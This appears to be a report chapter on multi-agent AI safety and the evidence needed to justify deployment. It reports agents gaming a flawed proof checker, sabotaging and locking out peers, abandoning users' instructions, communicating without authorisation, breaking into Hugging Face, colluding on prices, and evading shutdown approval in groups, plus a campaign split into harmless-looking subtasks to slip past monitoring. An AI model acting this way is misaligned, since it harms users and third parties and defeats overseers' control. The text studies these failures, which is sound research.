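The researchers tested eight models from 2025, with five runs each. To find out why groups fell short, they also automated half of each exchange. In one version the system made all the requests, and in the other it answered every request truthfully. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of the 204 tasks:

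| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-4.1-mini performed poorly in every version of the game. OpenAI's o3 was very good at asking and submitting, but its groups achieved little when the agents had to send each other information. About 39% of o3's private reasoning notes contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game did not involve bargaining.

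The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues class it as a failure to cooperate, but in the normal game these agents sent about 95 truthful replies for every 100 requests. Automating the requests should have made the game easier, yet their output fell by two thirds. They may have coped badly with so many requests at once, which would be a lack of skill rather than an unwillingness to cooperate.

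A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the maximum, while instructions that spelled out the best policy (ask, send, submit) raised it to 31%. The instructions helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did, even though the automated versions had suggested that it was unwilling to share. Because the better remedy differed between the two models, a designer would have to try both. The bonus could also have invited specification gaming, since agents began to send pieces nobody had asked for. But the game ignored duplicates, so agents earned nothing by sending the same piece twice.

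Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a standard capability rating was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a capable model may fail to cooperate, but it can't show how capability and cooperation are related in general, although the paper's title suggests that better models cooperate less.

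### Work that depends on other agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of Claude models. Here too, Anthropic placed the agents together without training them as groups.

Its groups did best when agents didn't depend on each other's work. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. Most of the group's advantage came from where it searched. In the sections that the lone agents had searched, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than either alone.

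Agents did much worse when building a computer game together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, submitting changes that had to be merged into one shared program. Groups of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but merged only a small share of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as CEO made little difference, and every group produced a bad game. A high share of merged changes is therefore not enough to show good teamwork, since agents can achieve it by working separately.

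### Agents with conflicting instructions

Users can also unknowingly give agents incompatible tasks. Anthropic told three copies of one model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

Agents from every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, in some cases with malware. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four types: those that ended by force, when one agent locked the others out; those that ended by passivity, when all but one gave up; those that ended by truce, when all three agreed to stop or found some other settlement; and those that never settled.

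With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Among the episodes that settled, most of those with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models took less than two hours.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before later restoring their access. On a real system, the lockout could have done damage before the truce. A truce also doesn't mean that the users got what they wanted. In many truces the agents cleaned up and asked a human to decide, but several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest between the programming languages. In one contest, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents dropped their users' instructions without asking anyone.

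None of these agents had harmful instructions. Each was doing an ordinary job that it could have finished alone without trouble, so testing the agents one at a time would not have produced the conflict.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Even agents with the same goal can choose badly if each knows something different. Suppose four agents must pick one of two job candidates. All four know the same three good points about candidate A. Candidate B has four good points, but each agent knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. All four agents therefore lean towards A, although together they know more good points about B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

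Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 problems per model about hiring, investment and property, in which the facts that everyone shared were misleading. The agents discussed each problem and then voted. Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Random choice would be right half the time, so for most models the discussion didn't overcome the misleading facts. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

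Trusting teammates more would help in this task but do harm if a teammate lied. In another experiment, an agent chose between options such as two routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that this might happen. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could have identified the liar from the contradictions. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

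Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so a model can learn to resist liars and still listen to a lone teammate with good evidence. But a general instruction to be more trusting, or more suspicious, would improve results on one task and worsen them on the other.

### When copies of one model choose alike

Groups of people benefit from their differences, but copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment on an early version of the game-building task, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. They then ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

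This weakens the usual reason for having several agents check something. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority misses it in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. More generally, if the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, averaging the estimates of $n$ agents reduces error only as much as averaging those of

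$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred copies are worth just over three independent agents.

Identical choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma in which requesting more often counts as defecting. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says this would work only if the agents were inclined to cooperate.

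In a pricing game, three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The explicit agreements are much clearer evidence of collusion than the matching prices, which sellers with equal costs could also reach through competition.

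Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson is more worried about agents that share both a model and surroundings. If something on a busy website or in a company's code makes one copy misbehave, it may affect every copy that reads it. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family.

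### A hundred agents and a flawed checker

Agents in a group can also respond very differently to the same event. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers put 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro together to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs, and their instructions prohibited cheating. The Indian Express reports that DeepMind published the study on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*.

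The agents had correctly proved 37 statements when one of them found a weakness in the automated checker, which then accepted worthless proofs. Other agents learned of it from the library and from messages, and within about 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. This is how the agents divided:

| What the agents did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the weakness | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then exploited it | 5% |
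| Objected | 24% |
| Never became aware of it | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the weakness, 24 behaved well and objected. The other 14 still closed every remaining problem with false proofs, because the first accepted proof closed a problem for good and a false proof was much quicker to write than a real one. The group's final score was 71 out of 71, even though those 14 agents had made almost half of its results worthless.

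The competition also put pressure on honest agents. According to Kumari, after seeing false proofs succeed, some of them began to act as if the real rules allowed anything the checker accepted.

The objectors warned others, filed bug reports and proposed sound repairs without being told to. Some stopped working in protest. Avalon-M1's agents, by contrast, almost stopped reporting a cyberattack as training went on. The Gemini agents had an official channel for complaints, which may have helped, but nobody read it during the experiment, and the agents could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem.

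The Indian Express quotes the researchers as recommending "graduated sanctioning and collective-choice rules", meaning penalties that grow with repeated offences and a way for agents to decide on rules together. The researchers also advise developers to give agents attractive channels that humans can monitor, because agents without such channels may set up hidden ones.

Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither, because no agent could impose a penalty and all the agents had legitimate channels. Penalties can also reduce a group's reward, as in the simulated game Harvest, where fines preserved the apples but used up much of what the group earned. Agents that exploit a weakness could also impose penalties on those that object. Because this is a case study of one group and one flawed checker, its percentages don't show how often other groups would cheat or object.

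Agents can correct each other when their group's rules give corrections some effect. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a shared platform where agents write proofs in a formal language. One agent built part of a proof on a theorem that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected theorem completed that branch of the proof. The two agents weren't competing to finish first, and a disproof is hard to ignore. This is a single success that the platform's developers chose to describe, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

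### What OpenAI's training reinforced

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes their behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals.

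OpenAI's technical report traces several of these behaviours to reinforcement learning. During training, one agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward. Other agents explored systems outside their task when the tools they needed were missing or broken, and training rewarded this because it sometimes led to a solution. During one training run of the model mainly responsible for the incident, such probing became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

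OpenAI says the communication probably began as a side effect of training with subagents. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool, because this helps them finish tasks. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to contact each other. Often one agent had left a note in a shared system, perhaps for its own later use, and another agent found it and realised there were other agents. Training then reinforced the contact.

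OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone. Once they could exchange answers, one agent's reward could depend on what another had shared. Each agent was now part of the others' environment, so part of the training had in effect become multi-agent reinforcement learning without anyone designing it that way.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is based on a review of past training records, and OpenAI does not report a comparison with a similar model trained without subagents. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, and that Anthropic probably uses similar training. He would be less worried if subagent training were the main cause than if agents learn to coordinate secretly as a general way to earn reward.

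Messages from peers also changed what agents tried to do. Some stopped working on their own task and collected whatever might be useful to the group. One agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve this, posted a go-ahead. Others read the same messages and refused to take part. Anderson thinks the group made its members' behaviour worse, but he cautions that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. If so, the agents that followed their peers were not typical.

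The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task the models had never solved as one they had solved. Agents looked for help when they had no way to finish a task and no reward for stopping.

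### How much the production setup helped

The agents in the incident ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during the same kind of evaluation. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate to less than a hundredth. OpenAI reports a similar drop for its coding product, Codex, in experiments it calls preliminary.

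The hundredfold reduction is strong evidence that a model's setup affects its behaviour, and that the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see anything similar. But OpenAI does not give the starting rate. If it were 20%, the reduction would still leave two cases in every thousand runs, and when agents can share what they find, one case may be enough to affect other agents. The setup doesn't change the model's training, so a customer who uses the model with other instructions and software can't assume the same reduction.

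OpenAI therefore plans to change the training as well. It is expanding the use of rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and ask for clarification or stop safely. It is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and keep to their original task and permissions.

Training agents to distrust others can have side effects. Anthropic trained a Claude model to resist hostile agents and to run a business. Anderson reports that the model then lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in a simulated vending-machine market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

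## When partial success justifies deployment, and when it does not

Every learned system described so far has faults, and so do the people and programs it would replace. A developer who waits for a perfect system will never release anything, but a system that performs well on average may still fail badly with particular partners.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a team of robots completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

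$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand episodes without a failure therefore put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million episodes without a failure. A single failure in the thousand episodes would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, so a developer who treats the bound as an estimate will usually be too pessimistic. But the bound is too low if the trials aren't independent or don't resemble real use. If the thousand episodes are 50 repeats of 20 situations, and the robots do the same thing each time, the test contains only 20 independent trials and the bound rises to 14%. Rare conditions also get few trials. If the floor is wet in 1% of episodes, the test includes about ten wet floors, and ten episodes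 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26% on wet floors.

Variety among partners makes testing harder still. Suppose a robot shares a junction with four others, each of which can be any of ten types. If order doesn't matter, the number of possible mixes is

$$\binom{10+4-1}{4} = 715.$$

A thousand episodes with each mix would take 715,000 episodes. With eight other robots there are 24,310 mixes.

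A developer who knows how often each mix occurs can draw test groups at random in those proportions. The $3/n$ bound then covers the overall failure rate, but not each customer's. A warehouse with an unusual mix uses it every day, so its robots could fail constantly while the overall rate stays low.

Testing only pairs of types would be much quicker because there are just 55 pairs, but it would miss effects that depend on the whole group, such as the rise in German petrol margins.

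### Copies that fail together

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots, each with a 0.3% chance of failing during a shift. If they fail independently, about three stop in a typical shift and the others work around them. If they share a policy and the same event makes them all fail, the average is still three failures per shift, but most shifts have none, and in about one shift in 333 all 1,000 robots stop and the warehouse can't keep working.

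*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) says this has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. Copying does make repairs easier, because one correction fixes every robot.

Some safety arguments from developers rely on evidence that a model doesn't pursue one harmful goal across many different situations. Anderson points out that many copies could still misbehave together in one particular situation, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

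### Deployment changes how others behave

Even a test that matches today's conditions may not match conditions after release, because people and other programs respond to the released policy $\pi$. The probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ then depends on that policy, so $P(s' \mid s, a)$ becomes $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap.

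In one hypothetical case, three competing booking programs in San Francisco learn to make phantom restaurant reservations so that their users always have a table. The restaurants' own programs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to dine. Records of past bookings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the restaurants began to overbook only in response to the phantom reservations.

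Trivedi and colleagues argue that such responses are hard to predict because a large release creates situations for which no past data exist, people also react to predictions about them, and the possible combinations of behaviour are too numerous to model. This is a good argument against relying on complete prediction. But a developer may only need to rule out the most harmful responses, and tests with partners that adapt could help with that.

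Trivedi and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call dynamic evaluation. The partners must adapt strategically, the testers must decide how far each side reasons about the other, and the results must be comparable across systems and groups of partners. The researchers know of no existing method that meets all their requirements. They also expect ordinary methods to keep working in narrow domains, so their argument applies mainly to systems whose users and competitors have a reason to respond.

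### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Making every agent in a group safe does not always make the group safe. Anderson describes a real case in which a hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to split a spying campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, and then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign from the separate parts.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that willingness to accept correction can also disappear in a group. An agent is *corrigible* here if it would rather wait for a human's approval than act immediately or switch itself off. The paper builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which models a single agent that is unsure whether its action would help or harm.

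Let $u$ be the action's true value to the human. The agent doesn't know $u$, but the human does. If the agent waits, the human approves the action with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means that the human makes more mistakes. Waiting prevents many harmful actions, but the human will sometimes block a useful one. Suppose the agent's belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It prefers to wait if

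$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the agent waits if $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range, it is confident enough in the action to take it without asking.

Whether two corrigible agents make a corrigible group depends on how the values of their actions combine. If the values add up, the group is corrigible. Agent 2's action then adds the same expected amount to each of agent 1's three options, which cancels when agent 1 compares them, so agent 1 makes the same choice as it would alone. The same proof works for any number of agents.

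When the values don't add up, this cancellation can fail. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two agents that each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the total value is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with $\sigma = \beta = 1$. These are the values each agent expects, with agent 1's first:

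| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is cancelled, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting gives it 0.49 and launching gives it 0.48. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching, and agent 2 then does better by launching too. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to launch without approval, although both expect to do better if both wait.

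To see why, suppose agent 2 launches. Agent 1's campaign then changes the total by $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. It would now wait only if the mean were at most 0.16, so it launches to avoid the risk that the human mistakenly runs only agent 2's campaign.

The example depends on fairly strong disagreement between the agents. If each agent valued its own campaign at less than 0.2 and the other's at the negative of that value, each would wait even if the other launched. The result also depends on human error. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the human always picks the best available option, and neither agent can gain by acting first.

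The model has one human and two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Each agent can also override the human's switch. An engineer could remove that ability by having separate software carry out the agents' proposed actions only after approval. Agrawal and colleagues call group failure "the norm" when values aren't additive, but the published paper plots only one non-additive rule and leaves the others to an extended version. The theorem still shows that testing each agent's response to a stop button can't establish how the group will respond, though how often real groups fail this way is unknown.

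In a more alarming example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act without approval, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each system should wait if it thinks the probability that the other will wait is above one-third. Two systems with no faults could therefore end up in the worse equilibrium if each thinks the other is unlikely to wait.

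### When developers choose different equilibria

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats deployment as a game in which each developer's move is the agent it releases. Developers may all want a fair result and still release agents that pursue it in incompatible ways. For example, one company's delivery robots might take turns at a loading dock, while another's give priority to whichever robot has more parcels. Both rules are fair and work well when all the robots follow the same one, but if it is one robot's turn and a robot from the other company has more parcels, both will expect to go first.

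*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) points out that research on mixed-motive games typically uses games with one cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. Many real situations are bargaining problems, which have several good outcomes, and agents disagree about which is best. An agent can therefore pass the usual tests of cooperation without learning to settle such disagreements.

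Clifton also warns that differing beliefs can lead to threats being carried out. Suppose an agent would lose 20 by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threat were carried out. It gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other side is committed to carrying out the threat. The threatening agent is committed and assumes its target puts this chance at 30%, so it expects the target to give in. But the target puts the chance at 10% and refuses, so the threat is carried out, which both sides wanted to avoid.

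Developers could prevent such failures by building one agent together, or by agreeing on which agents to release. More modestly, they could agree only on bargaining procedures for the most dangerous encounters. Even this requires competitors to share information about their agents, and it doesn't help with a developer outside the agreement.

### What the system would replace

The case for deploying a new system depends first on how often the current one fails. If the current system fails at a rate $h$, the new one needs about $3/h$ trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A system that fails often is therefore much easier to replace safely than one that rarely fails. The new system would need about 300 such trials if the current one fails 1% of the time, and about 30 million if it fails once in ten million uses.

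The comparison must cover the severity of failures as well as their number. A learned system might have fewer accidents than people and still fail in situations where a person rarely would, as the Go programs did against the ring attack.

Waiting can also cause harm. Suppose the existing system causes 20 injuries a year and the upper bound for the new one is 12. If the bound applies to real use, spending another year on tests would lead to at least eight injuries that deployment would have prevented. A cautious engineer would question whether the bound applies, especially if the tests used familiar partners. The engineer should then propose a specific test that could settle the doubt, because otherwise the same objection could delay any system forever.

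Some faults appear only after release, as OpenAI Five's did in public play. This is a reason for limited early use when failures do little harm, as in that video game, but a much weaker one when the first failure could injure somebody.

Supporters of deployment can also point out that AI systems have not yet caused a catastrophic coordination failure. Trivedi and colleagues answer that harm has already occurred, citing polarisation from recommendation systems and the Flash Crash in financial markets. They add that by the time a technology's harms are undeniable, people depend on it and correction is expensive. This argument applies strongly to a service that millions of people rely on for their work, but less to warehouse robots that the owner can replace with people the next day.

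The good record also covers only the systems that developers have released. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare, or worked in highly controlled places such as automated warehouses. A good record there is evidence that similar systems will behave as intended, but weak evidence that agents will do so when they deal with unfamiliar parties in open markets.

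Another argument is that competition will remove agents that cooperate badly, because users will abandon them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners and enough time to act before serious damage occurs. It also requires the harm to fall on the person who chooses the agent. A petrol station, for example, has no reason to abandon software that raises its margin at drivers' expense.

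### Narrow roles and staged release

A developer can reduce the evidence needed to justify deployment by giving the system less to do. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026, including insurers and online marketplaces, and found two common uses of language-model agents. Some helped employees with work that a person or program could check. Others dealt with customers but had tightly limited roles, such as extracting information from documents. Most companies had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately, so these uses are weak evidence about large teams of interacting agents.

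Limiting how agents communicate also helps. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the agents had been required to exchange a form, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would have stopped the booking until somebody filled them in.

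Staged release limits how many failures can occur before anyone notices. After $n$ uses without a failure, the $3/n$ bound implies at most $3m/n$ expected failures in the next $m$ uses. An operator willing to risk one expected failure per stage can therefore make each stage a third as large as the total so far, and would need about 24 stages without a failure to go from 1,000 uses to a million. Accepting three expected failures per stage would let the operator double the total each time and reach a million in ten such stages.

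This calculation assumes that larger stages resemble smaller ones. It fails if growth changes which agents interact, as when automated cars go from 5% of traffic to 50%. The operator then has to test the larger fleet as a new system. A staged release also needs a rule, written in advance, for when to stop or go back.

A fallback controller is a simpler policy that takes over when the learned one behaves unexpectedly. It must be safe for the group as well as for the individual agent. A robot that stops in an aisle is usually harmless, but if a hundred robots stop at once, they may block the fire exits. The fallback must also take over in time. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a group of software agents faster than people can intervene, so an operator who relies on a person to trigger the fallback needs to test how quickly that person can respond.

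### Should agents keep learning after release?

Most developers freeze a policy before release, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should keep learning. An agent's surroundings change because of its own actions and for other reasons, such as wear or new regulations. The designer's goals may also change, and new situations will always arise, so a frozen policy gets worse until somebody retrains it. The argument applies to systems that still receive a reliable reward signal after release and can't realistically learn a perfect policy beforehand, which excludes a program that has already solved checkers.

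In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using a system that learns from each match between a driver and a rider. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible later. Before a full release, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies in live service and compared the results. Behdin and colleagues report that the system increased revenue by more than $30 million a year and improved pickup times.

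The other main example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept, with an updated model every two hours or less. It began showing 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a 28% larger share of them.

Both systems worked well, but these figures don't compare constant learning with frequent retraining by engineers. In both cases, feedback arrives quickly and a single mistake does little harm. Neither system is a group of separate learners. If several companies' agents all kept learning from each other, each would face the non-stationarity that makes multi-agent training difficult.

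Continued learning also makes test results outdated. A thousand episodes without a failure support a bound on the failure rate of the policy that produced them, but an update may change that policy. Cursor Tab receives a thousand requests in about a fifth of a second, so its developer can collect new evidence almost immediately. A warehouse that runs 20 test episodes a day would need 50 days to repeat the test after each update.

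Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a frozen policy is safer than one that keeps learning in use, because engineers can test it thoroughly. They reply that a frozen policy will degrade as the world changes, and that retraining by people has its own risks. This shows that freezing a policy doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that learning in use is safer. They recommend monitoring safety throughout and keeping fallback policies ready. For dangerous work, an operator can also let a copy learn without controlling anything, test it, and then replace the frozen policy with the copy. This is slower than learning in use, but the tests apply to the policy that is running.

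### What researchers, institutions and developers recommend

Hammond and colleagues want developers to test agents together before release, study how well such tests match real use, and create protocols that let agents interact safely. They argue that aligning each agent with its owner isn't enough when the owners' interests conflict, and that errors acceptable in one agent could compound in a network. They acknowledge that they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness and help with cooperation. Their work is a good list of risks to check, but it can't establish whether those risks outweigh the benefits in a particular case.

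Reid and colleagues wrote their report at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. They let the amount of protection depend on the possible harm and leave the final decision to the organisation that deploys the agents. They distinguish three situations:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations share an environment and agreed rules, but each controls only its own agents.
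- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public networks with no central authority, so each organisation has to verify or distrust the others.

A company can misjudge which situation it is in. Its customer-service agent may appear to deal only with people, but a customer can send their own agent, and the company then needs protection against software it has never tested. The report covers agents based on language models and doesn't claim that its framework applies to other learned systems, such as robot fleets.

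According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, finds that failures by agents carry distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that interactions between agents create further risks. These findings support stronger testing and supervision, but they don't establish how low the failure rate must be before an operator may release a system.

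Developers still publish evidence mostly about single agents. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the documents released with new models contained only two sets of multi-agent tests, which were some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the simulated vending-machine market. The later document for Opus 5.5 added results for larger teams, but higher scores on long tasks don't show that a team is safe. Anderson considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report generally thoughtful and its view of present risks broadly reasonable, but he thinks it underestimates the chance that many copies will fail together, especially as developers do more multi-agent training.

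### Evidence for a low-stakes use

Suppose ten sorting robots from one maker work in a fenced area, where the worst likely failure is a jam that a worker clears in ten minutes, and the machines they would replace jam in 2% of shifts. If the robots jam in one of 300 varied test shifts, the upper confidence bound on their jam rate is about 1.6%, which is below the existing machines' 2%.

People who favour early deployment would probably accept less evidence than this, since a month of ordinary use would reveal most problems with little harm. A cautious engineer could also accept less evidence, provided the test used the actual floor, the full team of ten and the policy that will run. Tests against a trained adversary or another company's robots would add little, because neither can enter the area. The owner would have to test again before adding an eleventh robot or removing the fence.

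### Evidence for a high-stakes use

Cars from several makers that negotiate junctions without traffic lights are a much harder case. Suppose human drivers have a serious collision once in ten million crossings. The cars would need to make 30 million crossings without a serious collision to show that they are no worse. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 20 crossings a day would take about four years to make that many.

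Simulation could produce the crossings much faster, but only road tests can show whether the simulator is accurate. The cautious side would also want the makers to test their cars together, mixed in realistic proportions, and against adversaries and drivers who learn to exploit them. The tests should include a software fault that affects every copy at once and an order for all the cars to stop. Someone independent of the makers should be able to check the results.

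Supporters of deployment could accept these tests but object to waiting four years if human drivers are injuring people in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to start at low speed with safety drivers, so that a failure is less likely to kill anyone, and expand only as the record grows. Both sides should also measure how dangerous the junctions are today. If human drivers had a serious collision once in a million crossings, three million clean crossings would be enough, and the same fleet could complete them in five months.
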